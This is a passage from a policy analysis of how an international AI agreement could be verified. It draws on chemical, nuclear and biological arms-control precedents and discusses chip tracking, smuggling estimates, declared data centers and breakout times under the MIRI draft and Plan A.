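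The Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, and they were not on the schedules when the convention took effect. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet program, published their structures in 2008, but the parties did not list them. In 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, and the OPCW confirmed the agent's identity, as the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* recounts. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

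The Novichok used in the poisoning was already a chemical weapon under the general-purpose criterion, even though no schedule listed it. But states had no duty to declare laboratories that worked with unlisted Novichoks, which left a gap in verification.

In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding a family of these agents to Schedule 1, and the parties agreed in November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). At the same meeting, a Russian proposal added further agents. Chemistry World reports that these were the first additions since the convention took effect. They made the agents subject to the convention's strictest declaration and inspection rules, according to Costanzi Research. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration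 Obligations and Inspections* (2020), states had until 2 October to declare any undeclared facility already working with the new agents.

Earlier listing might not have prevented the attack. A lethal dose of a nerve agent is tiny, and even for Schedule 1 chemicals, a research laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year need not declare itself. The schedules are better at revealing preparations for war than for an assassination. The convention also lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another party's territory, but no government has ever done so. Openly accusing another state strains diplomatic relations, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

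### Launchers and missiles in place of warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads when they began to negotiate limits in 1969. A warhead fits in a truck, looks much like a dummy from the outside and has a secret design. But missile silos are large enough for satellites to photograph, and missile submarines take years to build in known shipyards.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles. Each side checked the other mainly with satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Neither had to admit inspectors, which the Soviet Union would not have accepted at the time.

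The freeze did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries were developing missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. By 1975 the United States had put 550 Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into silos. The agreement counted these as 550 units, although they carried 1,650 warheads. The negotiators knew about multiple-warhead missiles but could not agree to restrict them.

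SALT II, signed in 1979, set a special limit on missiles with multiple warheads. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted toward the limit, whatever it carried. Each country could watch the other's flight tests from outside, so it could classify the missiles without opening them. The treaty never entered into force, but both sides kept to its main limits for several years.

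The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. A total ban makes some checks easier, because finding a single missile proves a violation and nobody needs an exact count. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk because it still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one.

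The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads, which could be removed before the missiles were destroyed and then reused. It also did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. It collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile with a forbidden range. Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that it had that range, which could not be determined from the missile's appearance.

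The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 finally limited warheads, though at first indirectly. It assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and multiplied that number by the number of missiles of that type. Inspectors could look at the front of a selected missile to check that it carried no more than its assigned number, while covers hid the warheads' design. The treaty counted bombers generously. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry more than a dozen bombs.

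New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. It did not limit warheads in storage, so the United States or Russia could in principle put more on its missiles if the treaty ended. Over time, treaty limits moved from launchers to types of missile to individual warheads, and each step required more intrusive inspection. Launchers were a good place to start mainly because the two governments could check them before they trusted each other enough to do anything else.

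### A limit on the size of nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismometers in other countries can detect a large underground explosion. Verifying a complete ban would have required detecting very small explosions too, and both governments wanted to keep testing.

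The treaty allowed any number of tests below 150 kilotons. Tests of that size were enough to develop many modern warheads, and designers could test a more powerful one at reduced yield. The treaty therefore constrained the largest new designs without ending the arms race. A companion treaty in 1976 covered nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, and limited both single explosions and groups of them.

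Measuring the size of a test proved harder than detecting it. Seismometers record shaking, and how much shaking an explosion of a given size causes depends on the rock. The hard rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so American formulas tended to overestimate the size of Soviet tests. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests had stayed within the limit.

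The two countries had expected some error and had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They still had no way to settle the larger dispute. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. A new protocol then provided for on-site measurement of larger tests, using a cable that was buried near the explosive and crushed by the shock wave as it spread. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after the two countries signed it.

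A limit on training computation could cause a similar dispute, since inspectors would also have to infer the total. A small error would matter little for a run far below the limit, but a state with a run near the limit would want to know in advance how inspectors would calculate the total.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, and a global network of sensors monitors for them. The treaty is not in force because several states whose ratification is required have not ratified it.

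### The Biological Weapons Convention as a counterexample

In most of these cases, negotiators had a broad aim but chose to check something that a weapons program needs and that outsiders can count without learning too many secrets. States then shifted toward what was not counted. Iraq used unreported uranium, and the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. Governments usually responded by checking another object or measuring more finely, and seldom stopped checking the original object. The AI drafts that regulate several objects from the start may avoid some of the delay in closing such gaps, but governments would have to accept more inspection at once.

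Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention later used a similar general-purpose criterion, but it also has schedules, declared plants and an inspectorate, which the biological convention lacks. A party to the biological convention that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

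Governments accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections partly because they thought they were giving up little. The United States had already renounced the weapons in 1969, and many officials doubted their military value. There was also no obvious object to count. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a small vial of germs can become a large stock within days or weeks. A significant quantity of anthrax would therefore mean much less than a significant quantity of plutonium. Model weights are similarly hard to count because people can copy them at will.

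The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the convention gave them no right to visit the site, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program only in 1992.

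The convention still made biological weapons illegal for its members, gave them a reason to pass criminal laws, and covered new organisms without amendment. States can therefore agree on a purpose alone, and most may well comply. But the convention could not show an honest party whether a determined rival was complying, and the United States and China would presumably want that assurance before either slowed its own AI development.

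The discovery of the Soviet program also did not lead to stronger verification, as the discovery of Iraq's program had. From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare facilities and admit inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and of American defense research. The parties are instead expected to submit yearly reports about their laboratories, but many do not.

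## Chips as the regulated object

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave inspectors nothing to count, an AI agreement could have them count chips. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and a small number of factories make them. Duties can apply to making, selling, shipping, possessing and scrapping a chip.

The MIRI draft has rules for each of these stages. Under Article V, a state must give the Coalition Technical Body at least 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad, and must wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the body certifies its destruction, so an owner cannot report working chips as broken and keep using them. Article VI covers production and sale.

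### From the factory to the data center

Article VI aims to track every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Monitoring starts with fabrication, when a factory prints circuits onto silicon wafers. It covers the logic chips that do the arithmetic and the high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the logic chip and feed it data. Inspectors then follow the parts through testing, packaging (joining logic and memory into one unit) and assembly into servers. If inspectors cannot track what a factory produces, the factory must stop making AI chips until the technical body is satisfied.

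The rules for sales depend on the product and the buyer:

| Product | Sale within or between parties | Sale to anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Tracked, with a presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Needs authorization |

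The rules are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry and then withdraw. Because purchases would require consensus, the United States or China could stop the other from buying a lithography machine, the device that prints the circuits.

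The Executive Council may also cap the number of AI chips that the world makes each year. Even if inspectors know where every chip is, a large stock shortens the breakout time, the time a state would need to reach the forbidden result after deciding to break the agreement. The cap would let owners replace old chips and expand modestly. The draft gives no figure, and the United States and China would have to agree on one. If tracking proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips, although the world would lose the useful work those chips could have done.

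A country outside the agreement could still rent remote access to chips covered by the agreement. The draft permits this because inspectors would be monitoring those chips, but it leaves open the option of banning such rentals.

### Which chips count

All of this assumes that inspectors can tell AI chips from other chips. The draft defines AI chips as specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and adds that the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometer or finer technology as advanced, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops.

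For data centers, the draft mostly avoids the problem by adding up capacity. If chips can train or run AI models and together exceed the limit for a cluster, the owner must declare them, whatever the manufacturer calls them. This does not work at a factory, where there is no cluster to measure and inspectors have to decide which products to follow. For example, a graphics card for video games can also run AI models. The draft leaves the exact definition to an annex that nobody has written.

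A list of named products would be the easiest rule for a customs officer to apply, but it goes out of date with each new product. The American debate over export policy is partly about named products. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, while Congress has been considering a ban on the newer Blackwell generation.

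A performance threshold covers new products automatically. The draft's formula, "total processing performance," comes from American export controls. It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second gets the same score.

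Manufacturers can design chips to fall just below such a threshold. Nvidia developed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with the American limits then in force. It was far slower at arithmetic than an H100 but had more memory, which made it good at running finished models. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

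Counting memory would rank chips differently. The Ascend 950DT, a 2026 chip from the Chinese company Huawei, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100 but 1.8 times the memory (144 gigabytes against 80). Because the MIRI draft limits clusters by both measures, nine of these chips would be enough to require a declaration, whereas it would take 32 by speed alone.

A chip's processing speed matters most for training, but the speed at which it can read its memory often determines how fast it answers users. Epoch AI estimates that the 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's far more powerful B300. An agreement meant mainly to limit training can reasonably use processing speed, as long as it also includes a memory limit to cover chips like the H20.

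### A narrow supply chain, with a Chinese branch

Scher and colleagues think chip production would be fairly easy to monitor because so few companies can do each step. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and Epoch AI expects the company to sell 5.9 million in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore see most new AI computing capacity before it reached customers.

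China is building its own AI chip supply chain. Huawei designs the chips, SMIC makes the logic dies and CXMT makes the memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. American export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own before 2030.

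High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit on Huawei's chip output for now. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use memory made in China, while about 510,000 will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The other 750,000 chips probably use a slower, more common type of memory, which Huawei chose because it could not get enough of the high-bandwidth kind. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, and say that inspectors could recognize today's AI chips partly by how much of it they contain. A treaty that relied on high-bandwidth memory to identify AI chips would miss half of Huawei's production. Huawei designed these chips for running models, not training them, so the gap matters less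 for a ban on training than for a limit on total capacity.

Huawei has a small share of the market, but an agreement still has to track nearly all Chinese production. If someone diverted 1 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, the equivalent of 8,800 H100s, and ran the chips at half their rated 16-bit speed, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's upper limit, in less than three days. Huawei's less mature software would slow this down somewhat.

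Under an agreement that included China, inspectors would visit SMIC and CXMT as they would TSMC. According to Astral Codex Ten, joint control of new chips would be easy because every important factory is in the United States, China or a country that depends on one of them. An undeclared factory would be harder to control. China could not easily build a secret plant for advanced chips while it relies on foreign machines, but this would become easier if it learned to make its own. Chinese chips may also spread abroad. Malaysia is considering Huawei chips for its national AI program, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026).

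### How many chips have slipped through

American export controls offer the best evidence of how well governments can track chips after they are sold. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the smuggled chips had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

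Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It then scaled up the discounted total, assuming that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, and got a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling these chips inside China by their likely sales and added an allowance for buyers who import chips directly, which gave 700,000.

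The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. Nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light, and Epoch AI based its figure partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The dealer model follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents, so the similarity of the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it appears.

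Individual cases show that the quantities are large. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to ship $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers, according to the think tank FDD (2026). Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically alleges the arrival of only $510 million worth.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites had found servers equivalent to only about 86,000. A nuclear inspector would call the other 50,000 "material unaccounted for". As with plutonium, the gap does not prove that anyone diverted them.

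Trade statistics support the same conclusion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only chips named explicitly in public records, so its much lower total does not contradict the larger estimates.

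The implications for a treaty are unclear. Export controls are an American policy that China opposes, and selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. If Beijing had promised to track them, dealers could no longer advertise openly, and leakage might fall sharply. But if Beijing decided to cheat, the smuggling networks would supply it with chips that sales records list under another owner. The median smuggling estimate equals about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, twice the share that Plan A expects a joint search to miss.

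These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allow. A treaty that regulated only possession would not cover such rentals either.

### Registries and location checks

The MIRI draft would require each state to give the technical body a register of the chips in its covered clusters, with their type, location and serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. Governments have taken only small steps toward this so far. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked the country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia introduced its own controls on American chips later that year. In June 2026 its customs officers stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips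 worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

The US Congress is considering a broader rule, the Chip Security Act. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, meaning some way to check whether anyone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

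A location signal works by timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip replies using a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 kilometers of the server. This can confirm that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it can't determine what the chip is computing, and an unplugged chip sends no reply.

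The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which would let a smuggler who knew the date prepare. Allen, in testimony to a House committee, cited an investigation by The Information which found that smugglers had prepared for an inspection by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attaching them to other servers.

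The bill was close to passage in early December 2026. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

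The bill's main limitation for a treaty is that it covers only exported chips. It would help the US government find Nvidia chips in Asia, but would give the Chinese government no information about the much larger number in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

### Chips compared with plutonium

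Supporters of chip controls often compare AI chips with fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear bombs. If the comparison holds, an agency could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. For it to hold, chips must be necessary for dangerous AI, scarce, and possible to detect and count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes similar claims about computing power but doesn't draw the nuclear comparison.

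Developers need chips to build the most capable models, and the computation they use for training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, according to the board. But the number of chips needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. The IAEA can leave its significant quantity of plutonium unchanged for decades, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its chip threshold until it covered clusters too small to find.

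Time can also make up for a shortage of chips. A thousand chips running for 100 days can do roughly as much work as 10,000 running for ten. Someone with half the plutonium needed for a bomb cannot make up the shortfall by waiting. Chips can also be reused after a training run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium.

Chips are scarce because few companies can make them and demand exceeds supply, but many are already in use. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone was on course to add more than that in 2026. Nearly all of these chips do ordinary commercial work. Restricting them would affect hospitals, banks and anyone who uses a chatbot, whereas a government gives up little by restricting plutonium. For this reason, the MIRI draft presumes that sales between parties are acceptable.

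Chips compare best on ease of counting. Unlike plutonium, they come in whole units, so an honest owner's records should account for every chip. However, a serial number on a label is easy to copy, and inspectors cannot judge a chip's function or capability from its appearance. They would need each chip to have a built-in identity that a forger could not reproduce, and would need to test that identity on a sample of chips at each visit.

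Chips are much harder than nuclear material to detect from a distance. Inspectors can identify large data centers by their size and electricity use, but a crate of unplugged chips emits no radiation and looks like any other electronics. Establishing how chips were used in the past is even harder, because a training run, unlike uranium enrichment, leaves no lasting physical trace for inspectors to sample, and the owner can erase the records.

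Suppose a company has 20,000 declared chips. In February it uses them to train a forbidden model, and in March it goes back to using them to serve customers. An inspector who counts the chips in March will find that the number matches the declaration. To catch the violation, other states would have needed people or monitoring equipment in the building in February.

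## Data centers as declared facilities

Inspectors can install equipment only in buildings they know about. The MIRI draft therefore requires each state to keep its covered chip clusters in facilities that it declares to the other parties and opens to inspection. This requirement would matter less if chips had built-in features that reliably reported their location and use. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such features would take two to five years to develop, and they think the only alternative to declared facilities for now is to destroy the chips.

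### What a state must declare

The main part of a declaration is the register of chips, which the state updates every 90 days. The register must identify the chips and describe the interconnects, the links that carry data between them. Inspectors need the interconnect details because a thousand chips on fast links can train one large model together, while the same chips on slow links are better suited to running finished models.

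A state must give advance notice before anyone moves chips and let inspectors watch the move. If the chips cross a border, both states must coordinate with the Coalition Technical Body on the route and who has custody along the way. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and report the move afterward.

Inspectors must also be able to reach the site, and the draft suggests a limit of 12 hours' travel from an airport with scheduled international flights. A state may not scatter its chips over so many places that nobody could monitor them all, and the technical body can order it to use fewer sites. The START treaty of 1991 is a partial precedent, since under it the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons.

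Declaring a facility does not change who owns it. Microsoft could keep a large data center where it is but would have to allow inspections. A small company with 40 H100s might have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The US government could force such a move by eminent domain, but it would have to pay compensation.

### Why the line is at sixteen chips

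The draft covers any set of AI chips with more than sixteen H100-equivalents of speed, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, if the chips are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips work together over a network. Two H100 servers with eight chips each are exactly at the limit, so their owner need not declare them. A third server in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the rule.

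If two unrelated companies each keep ten H100s in the same office tower, the definition, read literally, counts all the chips as a single cluster, even though the companies may not know about each other's chips.

Scher and colleagues chose sixteen H100s partly because a forbidden training run on so few chips would be impractically slow. They also wanted to avoid regulating hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

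Clusters just above such a low limit are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They still say the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

Instead of the draft's single deadline of 120 days, an agreement could have states declare their largest sites first. They would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Inspectors could then begin with the sites they are best able to check, but a government that wanted to hide chips would have more time to do it.

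### Searching for undeclared sites

Analysts can spot large data centers in satellite images, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in such images. It recognized every site in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

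This is only one test, and the detection rate does not measure how often such a program would flag an ordinary building. In a nationwide search, even a low false-alarm rate could send inspectors to thousands of warehouses.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why the task gets harder at smaller sizes:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
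| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious.

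Electricity records can also help locate data centers, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But crypto mines, smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 crypto mines, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. This method also requires the electricity company's help, and an owner can avoid detection by generating power on site.

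Infrared images can reveal a building that stays at a steady temperature because its chips are always running. But any busy data center can show this pattern, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center contains AI chips.

A government could also build underground. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but someone has to place them near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. The owner may also be able to dampen the vibrations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal chips on the seabed. It notes that nobody had seriously investigated this before and that it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site large enough to train a leading model.

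Investigators can also look for the chips' owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and a government with access to sales records and tax files could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

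A search for data centers that covered only technology companies could miss some owners. It would have missed High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, which spent roughly $180 million on two data centers. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other companies in China had that many chips at the time, and all four were major technology companies.

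Outsiders can only estimate what a site contains, even when they know where it is. In November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for a Huawei site at Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). That difference equals 500 clusters at the MIRI draft's limit. Company statements are not a reliable substitute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with company announcements and found inconsistencies.

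All these methods work less well if a government is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be hard to conceal.

The limit in the MIRI draft is more than 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites find reliably. To find sites between those sizes, the draft relies largely on each government to search its own territory, using sales records, mandatory reports and the police, while international inspectors watch. This should work reasonably well against a company that is hiding chips from its government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much weaker if the government itself is cheating.

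They therefore add intelligence gathering, whistleblower protection, and "challenge inspections" of suspicious places. The draft's Executive Council must approve these inspections, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory unless the detailed rules make an exception.

### What concentration does for breakout time

Chips run as fast at a declared site as anywhere else. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at half its rated speed, could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours, before inspectors arrived. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10^24 FLOP, below the scale they consider dangerous, so a state trying to build superintelligence would probably need far more computation. A run a thousand times larger would take the same site almost eight months.

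Concentration improves other states' chances of using those months. A government that wanted to misuse a declared site would have to deceive the inspectors or throw them out, which would itself be a warning. Other governments would also know which buildings to disable if diplomacy failed. Scher and colleagues hope that this threat would deter violations. They do not require data centers to be far from cities, because they think states could usually shut one down without much harm to people nearby.

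Destroying chips would lengthen breakout time much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this option because the world would lose the chips' ordinary uses.

The draft also leaves most of the chips where they are, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread nuclear plants among countries. Since most AI computing capacity is in the United States, an American government that left the agreement would start with a large advantage.

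### Plan A's audited sites

Of the eight earlier proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft required states to gather their chips in monitored facilities. Plan A, published in the same month as their paper, also requires this. It calls its licensed, mutually audited data centers "whitesites". Under the plan, each government would regulate its own companies.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that owners could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He estimates that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

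The two plans differ most in how much hidden computing capacity they can tolerate. In Plan A, the declared sites keep growing and their AI systems keep improving, so a secret effort would have to catch up with far fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a government with 1.5 percent of the world's computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

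The MIRI draft stops progress at the declared sites, which makes even a small hidden stock of chips dangerous. At the end of 2025, 1.5 percent of the world's computing capacity was about 330,000 H100-equivalents. Running at half speed, they could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

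A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that China, if it started a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is as high as 1.5 million H100-equivalents because the scenario assumes a much larger world stock by then. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about secret projects, and the estimate needs more work.

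Breakout from declared sites is a greater problem for Plan A. If the deal collapsed after several years of growth, both countries could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing capacity as they had at the start. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the extra capacity "dry tinder". Kokotajlo says the data centers built after the deal should be destroyed if it breaks down. That would be hard to enforce, because each government would have to give up its newest data centers just when it most feared falling behind. Limiting the growth of computing capacity from the start would avoid this buildup, but secret projects would then have less to catch up with.

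### Military, mixed, rented and scattered sites

Military and intelligence agencies run data centers that exceed the limit, often for work unrelated to AI. The MIRI draft does not exempt them from declaration, but it allows different inspection methods. A sensitive site could have more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. One objection is that a government planning to cheat would do so where inspection is weakest. Neither the United States nor China is likely to ignore the other's military computing. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, for example, McFaul and Bresnick base their argument on the Chinese military's procurement documents.

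Inspectors who get more access can also learn military secrets while they check for violations. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Daley warns that better AI tools could make the tradeoff worse, since an inspector could use them to infer more secrets from the same records.

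Many data centers contain both AI chips and ordinary servers. The draft says states should "aim to avoid" this, because the other equipment makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. Separating them could be expensive, and Scher and colleagues concede that it may be more trouble than inspecting a mixed building. Inspectors would at least have to confirm that no AI chips were hidden elsewhere on the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking a building's design for secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

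Customers in countries outside the agreement may rent declared chips remotely, but the hardware register does not name them. A foreign government could rent through a shell company, and inspectors might not know whom to question about a suspicious job. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, but the MIRI draft is not one of them. A ban on customers from countries outside the agreement would be stricter, but it would also cut off hospitals and businesses there, and cloud companies would still have to find out who was renting.

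A cluster can also span several buildings. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* usually treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. The MIRI draft bases its definition on the connection instead. Suppose a company has twelve H100s in each of two buildings, joined by an ordinary internet line. The company need not declare the chips if the two groups work separately, but they become a covered cluster if they train a model together. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were doing to tell whether the company should have declared them. Epoch AI's approach is easier to apply, but it would cover some chips that never work together and miss distant ones that do.

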